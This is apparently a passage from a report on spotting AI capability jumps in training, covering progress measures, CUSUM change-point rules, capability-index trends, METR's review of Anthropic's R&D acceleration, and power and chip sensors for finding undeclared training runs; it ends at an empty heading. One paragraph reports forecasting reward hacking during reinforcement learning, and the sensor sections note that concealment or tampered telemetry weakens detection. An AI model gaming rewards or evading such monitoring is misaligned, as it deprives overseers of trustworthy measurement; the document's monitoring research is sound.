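The crudest internal signal is the slope of the total loss, which changes only after a transition has begun, and for most skills by too little to notice. Measures of a single skill are more sensitive. Researchers who have worked out how a trained model performs a task can define a progress measure, a number that tracks how much of the necessary mechanism has formed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that in grokking on modular arithmetic, such measures rose gradually during the long plateau in test accuracy. The survey describes similar sequences in language models. Attention patterns that follow grammar appeared before scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement. Circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau that preceded rapid gains in factual knowledge.

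Researchers usually derive a progress measure from the finished model and then apply it to earlier checkpoints, so they cannot derive one this way for a skill that no model has yet learned. A developer could still use the approach for a known dangerous skill by studying it in an existing model and looking for the same mechanism in the next one. This assumes that the new model will perform the task in the same way.

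Brief fine-tuning can also give early warning of a new skill. The survey cites work showing that models fine-tuned on a task acquire the skill at a lower level of general capability than they otherwise would. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, researchers used small models to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the skill. If a checkpoint fails a test but passes after brief fine-tuning, the skill may be close to appearing. This method requires a test for the skill and takes longer than checking losses the developer has already recorded.

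Reinforcement learning has its own signals, such as how far the model has drifted from its starting behaviour and how varied its outputs are. According to the same survey, a predictor that combined such measures forecast later reward hacking with a ranking score of 0.82. Reward hacking is a behavioural fault, not a capability gain, but the result suggests that researchers could also look for early signs of jumps during reinforcement learning.

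### The bifurcation signal

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposed a signal that requires neither test questions nor right answers. It comes from a small statistical model, called a probe, which tries to describe the network's activations as a set of equally wide clusters. The probe has no effect on training. Its precision, β, is 1 divided by the variance within each cluster. At first all the cluster centres can sit together at the overall mean. Yang shows that this arrangement becomes unstable when β passes a critical value

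β_c = 1 / λ_max

where λ_max is the largest variance of the activations along any direction. In other words, the centres start to separate once the clusters are narrower than the widest spread of the data. If λ_max is 4, then β_c is 0.25. Clusters with a variance of 5 give a ratio β/β_c of 0.8, below the critical point, and clusters with a variance of 2 give a ratio of 2, above it. This kind of splitting is a bifurcation, and the ratio is the signal.

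In grokking experiments, the ratio passed 1 within 34 to 60 steps in all 15 runs. Twelve of the runs grokked, after about 8,900 steps in the main setting. The other three, trained without weight decay, did not grok within 50,000 steps. An alarm set to go off when the ratio passed 1 would have caught all twelve but also raised three false alarms.

Yang interprets the crossing as the point at which grokking becomes possible, and uses the weight decay to predict how long grokking will take. The delay was about 8,900 steps at a weight decay of 1.0 and 147,000 at 0.1, and a power law fitted the delays at weight decays in between well. Yang fitted the power law to this one task, so a developer training a language model has no equivalent.

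The evidence from image models is weaker. In one experiment, the ratio changed eight epochs (passes through the data) before a measure of clustering accuracy did, but the representation was collapsing at the time, so the change was an early sign of damage, not of a new ability. The lead times in these experiments also come from only one random seed per condition, and the thresholds were set afterwards.

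In a Pythia language model with 160 million parameters, activations at the layer Yang examined varied about 380 times as much along one direction as along the average direction. A probe attached to them therefore starts out beyond the critical point, so there is no crossing to detect. Yang did observe a crossing when training a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations, a second network that re-expresses them as combinations of a few features. But the language model was frozen throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether the signal precedes a skill that a language model gains in training.

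### A test with a known answer

The strongest negative evidence comes from an experiment in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, October 2026). Kakati trained small image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of features, without using labels. A simulator generated each picture from three known quantities, so Kakati could measure at every checkpoint how accurately a simple formula recovered those quantities from the features.

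In nine of ten runs with the default settings, this accuracy rose, then fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. Across all the declining runs in the comparison, the median peak accuracy was 0.97 and the median final accuracy was 0.77. Yet the training loss kept falling. Kakati also tracked ten other signals that researchers use to judge encoders without labels. After the decline began, eight of the eleven signals indicated that the declining runs were better than the runs that kept what they had learned.

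Kakati then applied three standard change-point tests, which are statistical rules for deciding whether a process has changed, and counted an alarm as timely if it came within ten epochs before or after the decline. Even the best combinations of signal and test gave timely alarms in only 9 of 26 scored declines. Three signals reached that number. One of them raised alarms in two of the 13 runs without a decline, another in five, and the third in six or seven. The training loss gave at most four timely alarms. These figures are generous because the best combinations were picked afterwards, whereas someone monitoring a real run would have to choose one of more than 150 before it began.

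One variant, which Kakati had computed by mistake, did far better, flagging 23 to 25 of the 26 declines in time with at most one false alarm. Like the grokking measures, it succeeded because it targeted the thing that changed. But it relied on groups of images that shared one of the three known quantities and differed in the other two, and nobody could build such groups for a real training run without already knowing what the encoder was supposed to learn.

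The experiment tested declines in self-supervised image encoders with about 0.7 million parameters, not gains in language models. A signal that misses a decline might still detect a gain. Kakati also tried only three change-point tests and notes that others might do better. The result still gives developers reason to be wary of any general-purpose measure of training health, because most of these measures improved while the encoders got worse.

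### Using the signals now

At present, these signals are best used to decide when to test more often. If an alarm comes before a jump, testing the model fully right away would find nothing. The developer would have to keep testing for as long as the lead time might last, and treat early passes with caution.

Even a poor alarm could be affordable when used this way. In the earlier example, a full test cost 100 units, so monthly testing over a 90-day run cost 300. Suppose each alarm leads to four extra full tests over the next 20 days, and half of all uneventful runs raise one alarm. The average cost of testing an uneventful run would rise to 500 units, compared with 1,800 for a full test every five days. But a developer should not postpone a scheduled test because no alarm has been raised, since Wang and colleagues' alarm missed every grokking run in one group.

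A developer could also record losses on a fixed probe set throughout each run and save checkpoints more often whenever a signal changes. Researchers could then test every proposed signal on the same finished runs, including those without a jump, to measure each signal's false-alarm rate.

Nobody has publicly shown that any of these signals gives early warning of a capability jump at frontier scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* finds that nearly all the evidence is retrospective, including the evidence for the local learning coefficient, a widely studied measure of how flat the loss is around a model's current parameters. The survey also cautions that the numerical results from grokking have not been shown to transfer to large-scale pre-training. A convincing trial would fix the signal and the threshold before a large run, log each alarm as it occurred, and only then compare the log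 with the test scores. Goodfire, which is to analyse OpenAI's models during training, may be able to run such a trial.

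## Telling a jump from noise and from the trend

When a developer tests its model every day, a higher score may reflect a new skill, improvement at the usual pace, or chance. If a model gets about half of 200 questions right, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, so a four-point rise on one day is weak evidence of a real improvement. If the score stays four points higher for ten days, chance is an unlikely explanation.

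Statisticians call this the change-point problem, and Kakati tried to solve it for image encoders with three tests. A rule that flags only single extreme scores misses small, lasting gains, while one that averages scores over a long period detects jumps late.

### The CUSUM rule

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up weak evidence from successive observations. For each checkpoint, the monitor takes the difference between the score and the value that the trend predicted, and divides it by the standard deviation. Call the result x_t. The rule keeps a running total, S, which starts at 0:

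S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. Subtracting the allowance k each time makes the total drift downwards while scores are normal. Without the floor at 0, a long uneventful period would build up a large negative total that a later jump would first have to cancel. Designers usually set k to half the size of the shift they most want to detect.

In this invented series, k is 0.5 and h is 5. The model's true ability rises by one standard deviation after the fourth checkpoint.

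| Checkpoint | x_t | S_t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 11 | 1.4 | 5.5 (alarm) |

No score in the table is two standard deviations above the prediction, so a rule that required one extreme result would have missed the change. S was last at 0 at checkpoint 4, which suggests that the model changed between checkpoints 4 and 5.

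CUSUM depends heavily on the predicted trend. With these settings, it raises a false alarm about once in 940 checkpoints if the prediction is right on average. If the prediction is consistently too low by 0.3 standard deviations, it raises one about once in 100 checkpoints. A model improving slightly faster than expected can therefore set off the alarm without any jump. Leaked answers or a changed prompt can also set it off, since either would raise every later score.

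### How long detection takes

When false alarms are rare, the average delay of a good rule is approximately

delay ≈ ln(A) / I

where A is the average number of observations before a false alarm and I is the information that each observation carries about the change. For normally distributed noise and a shift of δ standard deviations, I is δ²/2. If the developer accepts one false alarm per 1,000 observations, ln(A) is 6.9.

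| Shift (standard deviations) | Information per observation | Delay (observations) | With daily checkpoints | With quarterly releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 55 | 8 weeks | 14 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 2 weeks | 3.5 years |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 days | 10 months |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 days | 5 months |

The formula leaves out some smaller terms. A fuller calculation for CUSUM gives about 10 observations instead of 14 for a shift of one standard deviation, which is still two and a half years of quarterly releases.

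One false alarm per 1,000 releases is much too strict a standard for a company with four releases a year, because it allows only one false alarm every 250 years. The detection delay depends on the logarithm of A, the average interval between false alarms, so accepting ten times as many false alarms shortens the delay by only 4.6 observations for a one-standard-deviation shift.

Reducing the noise helps much more. With 1,800 questions instead of 200, the standard deviation falls to a third, so a gain that was one standard deviation becomes three and the delay falls from 14 days to a day and a half. Both tests take about 2,760 questions after the jump to detect it. The larger test reaches that total sooner, but it also uses nine times as many questions on every day when nothing has changed. A developer could use 200 questions a day and switch to 1,800 once S passes 2, which would happen at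 the seventh checkpoint in the invented series.

### Many runs at once

Suppose a network follows ten training runs and tests five dangerous skills in each, which makes 50 series. The simplest extension is to run a separate CUSUM on each series and raise an alarm when any of them passes its limit. If each series produces a false alarm once in 1,000 days, the network as a whole will have one about every 20 days. To bring the network back to one false alarm in 1,000 days, each series can have only one in 50,000 days. For a one-standard-deviation shift, this lengthens the detection delay from about 14 days to 22, a modest increase given that the network is watching 50 times as many series.

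Averaging the 50 scores into one number would be a serious mistake because it can greatly delay detection. If only one skill in one run improves, the average moves a fiftieth as much as that skill's score, while its noise is still about a seventh of a single score's. Each day's average therefore provides only a fiftieth as much information about the jump, and the detection delay grows to about 690 days.

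Combining scores helps when several of them change together. If four independent tests of hacking ability all rise by one standard deviation, adding their evidence cuts the detection delay from 14 observations to about 3.5. A network can keep a total for each skill and another for each group of related skills, as long as it counts all of these totals when it sets the limits.

### Comparing one model with the next

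Finished models are harder to compare than checkpoints because they are few and the benchmarks change as models reach top scores on the old ones. To address this, the research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together from all the available results. If models A and B have scores on one benchmark, and B and C have scores on a harder one, B's results link the two benchmarks, so the index can place A and C on the same scale.

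Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that works in a similar way. A model with ability θ answers question j correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ − b_j)))

where b_j is the question's difficulty and a_j measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If b is 150 and a is 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 has a 50% chance of answering correctly, one at 160 has 73%, and one at 170 has 88%.

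Epoch AI's scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. These units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In an analysis of data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024. The 13 record-setting models used to fit this line typically lie within about 1.2 points of it.

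A model has to score well above the trend line to be clearly exceptional, because the scores are uncertain. On 9 June 2026 the trend line was at 162.0, and Epoch's 90% prediction interval for a new record-setting model ran from 158.9 to 166.9. To score above that interval, a model would have had to beat the trend line by almost five points, which put it about four months ahead of the trend. One in 20 ordinary record-setting models would do so by chance.

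The three-month detection time simulated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the work behind the index, applies to a lasting change in the pace of progress across the whole frontier. The researchers knew when the simulated acceleration began and that it doubled the pace. People monitoring real training don't know either of these things, and their baseline trend may be wrong.

### When the trend itself breaks

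Any sufficiently flexible curve will fit past scores well, so a good fit is poor evidence that progress has accelerated. Epoch AI therefore compared curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. Using the results up to a cutoff date, it fitted eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then measured each curve's errors over the next six months, moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the process.

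Epoch compared how well different curves predicted four measures of capability. For three (the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index), the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had brought a one-off step in capability and made progress two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could say that progress had sped up but could not give a precise rate.

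The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML programming benchmark, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier data for this benchmark, too little to confidently rule out a break. The three measures that accelerated cover mostly programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress in other fields may have been slower.

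Epoch's later table shows how soon an outsider could have noticed the break. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, the new line was already 4.7 points above the old one, nearly nine months of progress at the earlier pace. But o1-mini, the better of the two models, scored 136.6, which was high but still within the old line's 90% interval, which extended to 137.7. The next record-setting model, o1, scored 142.7 in December, clearly above the interval's upper limit of about 139. Recognising one of the largest breaks on record would therefore have taken a second model and three more months. It might have taken longer in practice, because Epoch fitted the old line using results up to February 2025, which an outsider would not yet have had.

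### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced the same problem with one model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. The model's system card, which describes the company's tests of it, placed it on Anthropic's own version of the index. This version includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic's earlier models had followed a fairly steady line, and Mythos Preview was far above it.

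Anthropic expressed the change as a rate by fitting one line before a chosen breakpoint and another after it. The result depended on the choice of breakpoint.

| Breakpoint | Earlier pace (points a year) | Later pace (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Both ratios depend largely on the same new score. With a later breakpoint, the same gain occurs over less time, so the slope is steeper. The 4.3 ratio is especially fragile because Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the gain to human research but gave no details of that research.

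The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, gave a more useful figure. Anthropic fitted a line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above this line, or five months ahead of the trend, while Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 above it, within the usual scatter. For comparison, Epoch's prediction interval in early April extended 4.6 points above its own line. Mythos Preview was so far above the trend that it justified an alarm, though not by a wide margin if Anthropic's scores are about as uncertain as Epoch's.

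An alarm of that kind would not have shown what had changed. Mythos Preview might have been an exception, with later models returning to the old trend. It might have been a permanent step up, with progress then continuing at the old pace. Or the pace itself might have increased. These explanations predict very different scores for later models, but all three fit the score available in April.

| Explanation | Points above the old line in April | In July | In October |
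|---|---|---|---|
| One exceptional model | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A permanent step | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A faster pace, with the break at Opus 4.5 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| A faster pace, with the break at Opus 4.6 | 6 | 19 | 32 |

Opus 4.7 gives little evidence for choosing between them. It was weaker than Mythos Preview, so it didn't set a record or change the slope of the frontier. Any speedup Mythos Preview gave Anthropic's research would also have had little time to affect Opus 4.7, which appeared nine days later. The result does suggest that whatever produced the gain had not improved all of Anthropic's models at once.

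The scores of later public models suggested that Anthropic had made one large gain rather than moved to a faster pace, and that the industry as a whole had kept to its earlier pace. Epoch AI's September table omits Mythos Preview but includes Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June and which scored 162.5, only half a point above the industry's line. Opus 4.6 had been 2.2 points below the line in February, so part of Anthropic's apparent acceleration came from catching up with OpenAI. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6, about two points below the line.

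By November, Globaia's public dashboard of AI trends showed Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174 on the Epoch index. This appears to break the trend, since Epoch's September line predicted 167.7 for early November with an upper limit of 173.7, but the two aren't directly comparable. Epoch recalculates the entire index as it adds models and benchmarks, which changes older scores. For example, GPT-4, from March 2023, is at 122 on the dashboard but 126 in Epoch's September table. A fair comparison would require refitting the September line on the new scale.

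### METR's assessment from inside Anthropic

Better evidence about Anthropic's pace came from unreleased models. METR worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It saw information about training and computation, received the unreleased models' results, and interviewed staff. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

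METR plotted Anthropic's models over time on the company's version of the index and compared the slopes before and after October 2025. Globaia reports that the score rose by about 15 points a year before that date and about 29 points a year afterwards. The ratio of the two slopes was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the unreleased models included three that finished training between July and October, which METR called Models 2, 3 and 4.

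The estimate had been rising as more models became available. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had given a figure of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR attributed most of the difference from its own figure to the newer unreleased models.

METR also judged more broadly, from the interviews and other internal evidence, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Its best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. In informal polls, employees using the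 latest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence. People had answered quickly, and faster individual work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

### A step or a faster pace?

METR's results make the steepest reading of Mythos Preview very unlikely, because a ratio of 4.3 is far outside METR's interval. METR's central estimate of 29 points a year almost exactly matches the pace Anthropic calculated in April with the break at Opus 4.5. If the old and new trend lines met in October 2025, the newest models would be about 14 points above the old line a year later, more than twice as far above it as Mythos Preview was. A single permanent step of 5.8 points would not explain that gap, but several successive steps would.

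The ratio alone is weaker evidence of a faster trend than it appears, because a single step can also raise it. If Anthropic's pace had stayed at 15 points a year, apart from one step of 5.8 points in the middle of the year METR studied, a straight line through evenly spaced models from that year would still rise by about 22 to 24 points a year, depending on whether it has to meet the earlier line. That would look like a speed-up of 1.4 to 1.6 times, around the bottom of METR's interval. Ruling out a step requires checking whether the models after Mythos Preview kept moving further from the old line.

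Commentators disagree about whether the data rule out a one-time jump. thezvi accepts that the public models alone fit a one-time jump at Mythos Preview, but argues that the internal models do not. Writers at the publication Scheme, whose argument Globaia summarises, think a one-time jump still fits the data just as well as a process in which each gain speeds up the next. If one larger training run caused the jump, they put the real speed-up at 1.2 to 1.5. METR's central estimate favours thezvi's reading, but it depends on three recent models from one company, so results from a few more models could change it.

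The comparison group also makes a large difference. Adding other companies' models to the trend reduced METR's ratio from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offered two interpretations. If Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, some of its later progress was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. But if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, 1.4 is too low. Epoch's scores for Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 somewhat support the first interpretation.

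METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate general progress because it covers tasks with answers that are easy to check. It added that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look fast. According to Globaia, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computation between safety and capability work before METR had reached conclusions about it.

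The largest gap is in what outsiders can verify. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. His agreement adds some credibility to those conclusions, because a company under pressure to slow down has little reason to endorse an inflated estimate. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome rapid progress.

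### A threshold inside the margin of error

The size of the speed-up matters partly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for it. The company must recognise a "dramatic acceleration" when progress is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's report that Anthropic had already met this threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic had told prospective investors that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

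The benchmark data give an estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so they cannot establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Such a threshold needs a rule for uncertain cases. Anthropic could, for example, act as if it had crossed the threshold once the probability of having done so passed 25%. Without such a rule, the company can keep waiting for better evidence while the pace continues to rise.

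Anthropic's policy also has an early-warning threshold. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed that threshold. METR also thought that Anthropic's public August report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public learned of METR's view 113 days after 15 July. That delay may be acceptable for a change of pace that develops over a year, but it would be much too long for a dangerous skill that appears within one training run.

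## What sensors at a compute cluster can reveal

Instruments at a compute cluster can show that its chips are training a model and help bound how much computation the training has used, but they cannot show what the model has learned. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) had a chip perform all the calculations of training but discard every update to the model's parameters, so the model learned nothing. A detector on the chip's power supply flagged every part of this run, just as it flagged real training.

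Cluster sensors help find undeclared training runs so that someone can test the models. A power meter reading might be the only reason anyone asks to test a model from such a run. Sensors also help check what developers say about the runs they have declared.

### Following the rhythm of training

Large-scale training is synchronous, so no chip can start the next iteration until the slowest has finished. This makes the site's power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm, which appears as a narrow line near 1 Hz (one cycle a second) when an analyst splits the power signal into frequencies. Inference, the use of a trained model to answer requests, produces no such line because requests start and finish at different times.

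The line drifts, which makes it hard to detect. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent for anything from seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a tracking method from sonar. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the strength of the signal, S, at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. The contrast of frequency k in frame j is

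L_kj = ln S_kj − ln(median S in frame j)

The tracker then looks for the highest-scoring path through the frames, taking one frequency from each. To calculate a path's score, V, it adds up the contrasts of the frequencies on the path, subtracts one for each step of 0.0625 Hz that the path moves between frames, and divides the result by 36. In the simulations, a threshold of about 0.91 gave false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows without a large training run. A line that never moved would have to be about 2.5 times as strong as the typical frequency to reach that threshold.

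A simple search for a fixed frequency found 98% of simulated training windows when the rhythm held steady, but 59% when the rhythm typically strayed by 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. The tracker, which follows the line as it drifts, found every window at 0.1 Hz and 0.4 Hz, and 96% at the largest drift the researchers simulated. Deliberate concealment lowers the detection rate, though it can be costly for the operator.

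A modest meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each one over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second blends the high-power and low-power phases of an iteration, and detection drops to 32%. Two readings a second can represent only rhythms up to 1 Hz. Faster rhythms show up at false, lower frequencies, where the tracker can still find them. A meter that filters out these false signals would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band. An ordinary billing meter is too slow, since it typically records one total every 15 or 30 minutes.

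Harmless loads, such as a scientific program that repeats the same calculation or a large batch of inference jobs, can produce a similar line. Bulk evaluation of a model is one such job, so testing a checkpoint could set off the alarm. The power controller on a single A100, an older NVIDIA chip, produced a line at 0.31–0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. This source should matter less at a large site because separate controllers are not synchronized. With 10,000 chips, their combined line would grow about a hundredfold, while a synchronous training line would grow 10,000-fold. Inspectors could also keep a list of each site's known lines, as physicists do when they search for gravitational waves.

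The method's greatest weakness is still the lack of real measurements. Operators treat facility-scale power data as proprietary, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated training from published figures, such as a 30% drop in power while the chips exchange results. They built the inference model themselves and had no measured traces to compare it with. A single chip is a poor substitute for a cluster because it has no other chips to wait for. On one A100 drawing about 370 watts, the rhythm changed the power draw by only a few watts.

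The simulations also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time generating attempts at a task. That work is closer to inference, so the line may be weaker or less regular at that stage.

### From five-minute readings to a verdict on a run

A site without a large training run would still set off about three false alarms a day if each five-minute window had a 1% chance of one. A verifier therefore needs a rule for combining windows. Kimpson and colleagues compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows that contain no large training run:

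p = (1 + number of those windows that score V or higher) / 5,001

A small p means that the score would be unusual without training. They convert it into an evidence value,

e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiply the evidence values of successive windows together. The alarm goes off when the product passes 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate that the verifier accepts for the whole period of observation. If α is 0.1%, the limit is 1,000. In this invented series, the alarm comes after half an hour.

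| Window | p | e | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 15.8 | 28 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5 | 140 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1 | 140 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 10 | 1,398 (alarm) |

The rule works because, without training, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the average evidence value 1. If the windows are independent, the average of the product also stays at 1, and the chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. The verifier can therefore stop as soon as the product is high enough. The rule raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

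The smallest possible p-value, 1/5,001, gives an evidence value of 35, and two windows with that value are enough to trigger the alarm. If every window had a p-value of 0.1, the alarm would go off after 16 windows, or 80 minutes.

Windows from one run are not independent, however, because they share the same chips, the same background jobs and a similar rhythm. This makes it risky to calculate a run's detection probability from the average window. Suppose the tracker detects training in half of all windows. If the windows were independent, the chance of detecting nothing in an hour would be about one in 4,000. But if half of all runs are visible in every window and the other half in none, the tracker misses half of the runs however long it monitors them.

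Lasting conditions at a site can also cause false alarms. A harmless machine whose rhythm gave a p-value of 0.04 in every window would push the product past 1,000 in 40 minutes. The one-in-1,000 guarantee would not apply, because every window would reflect the same coincidence. Kimpson and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold on readings from the site when no training is running, but such periods may be hard to find at a cluster that trains models almost continuously.

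### How closely energy bounds computation

A power meter also records energy, which limits how many operations the chips can have performed. If C is the number of operations, r the average energy of each and E₀ the overhead, such as the power that idle chips draw, the total energy is

E = r · C + E₀

Most of the uncertainty comes from r. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the total energy per operation on an A100 at 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The chip's number format accounted for most of the range, and the data being processed accounted for about a factor of two.

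At these rates, 100 gigawatt-hours could power from 1.8 × 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^26 operations. An inspector who knew that the chips had used 16-bit numbers could narrow this to between 1.6 × 10^26 and 3.3 × 10^26. The true number could be even lower, since chips also use energy while idle.

The meter is probably more useful for tracking growth within a run. If a developer has promised a test each time training computation doubles, and the type of work stays the same, energy use should roughly double between tests. The inspector can then notice that a test is overdue without knowing the exact value of r.

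Excluding undeclared work is much harder. Kimpson and colleagues calculated the most undeclared work a machine could do without an energy reading revealing it. They expressed this as a multiple of the work the machine could have done over the same period in the declared number format. The multiple can exceed 1 because chips perform some operations faster than others. Each row of this table adds to the knowledge in the rows above it.

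| What the inspector knows | Undeclared work that the reading cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| The declared work and its number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again under the same conditions | 0.34 |
| That any undeclared work costs at least as much per operation as two realistic examples | 0.071 |
| That the chips were active throughout | 0.059 |

The 1.16 figure is a worst case. In experiments, the researchers demonstrated 0.41, which is still a lot of computation. The much lower values depend on knowing the chip's clock speed, which inspectors cannot currently verify independently. All the figures come from single chips, and the researchers give none for a whole facility. If the figures applied to a cluster able to perform 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, the worst case would leave room for another 3.5 × 10^26 operations, and the strictest conditions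 would leave room for another 1.8 × 10^25.

### Readings from the chip

Chips have built-in sensors. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters once a second, covering processor and memory activity, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data passing to and from the host computer. None of the counters exposes the model or its training data. Rahman and Tajdari collected data from 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA chip to build a classifier that labels each 30-second stretch as training or other work.

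The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. It also worked on unfamiliar hardware. For each of the nine chip models, it was at least 99% accurate when the researchers built it using only data from the other eight. But their largest machines had eight chips, a tiny fraction of the number in a frontier cluster.

A false-positive rate of 3.06% is too high for anyone to act on single readings. A chip that runs only inference would set off about 88 false alarms over the 2,880 half-minute intervals in a day, and 10,000 such chips would set off about 880,000. Requiring many chips to agree would remove most of these if the errors were independent, but chips that run the same inference service would tend to be misclassified at the same time.

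The results also depend on genuine readings, and the operator controls the software that sends the counters to the verifier. Rahman and Tajdari call for three protections: a source of readings that the operator cannot alter, hardware signatures on the readings sent to the verifier, and a check at start-up that the system is running the approved monitoring software. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the tamper-resistant readings and verified software that this requires do not yet exist.

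A verifier can avoid this dependence by attaching its own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and unrelated computing with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power while the chip updated the model's parameters. The drop occurs because memory speed limits this step. The method requires physical access to the hardware, probably with inspectors on site, and nobody has shown that one probe can cover several chips.

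Kimpson's detector, also tested on an H200, learns only what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. During a test day, it detected all 188 periods of undeclared training that Kimpson scored, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only half an hour of that time. The true false-alarm rate during active work could therefore be as high as six an hour.

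An alarm from this detector shows that the chip is running something undeclared, which may not be training. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time while the chip ran undeclared, ordinary non-AI programs. The detector also needs a complete set of reference recordings. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time, a mistake that an inspector would notice at once. A different calibration error was more dangerous because it made the detector miss all 188 periods without raising any false alarms. Inspectors can expose such a failure by running known training on the chip. The faulty detector flagged 0.17% of this training, and the working one flagged all of it.

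### Checking the operator's account

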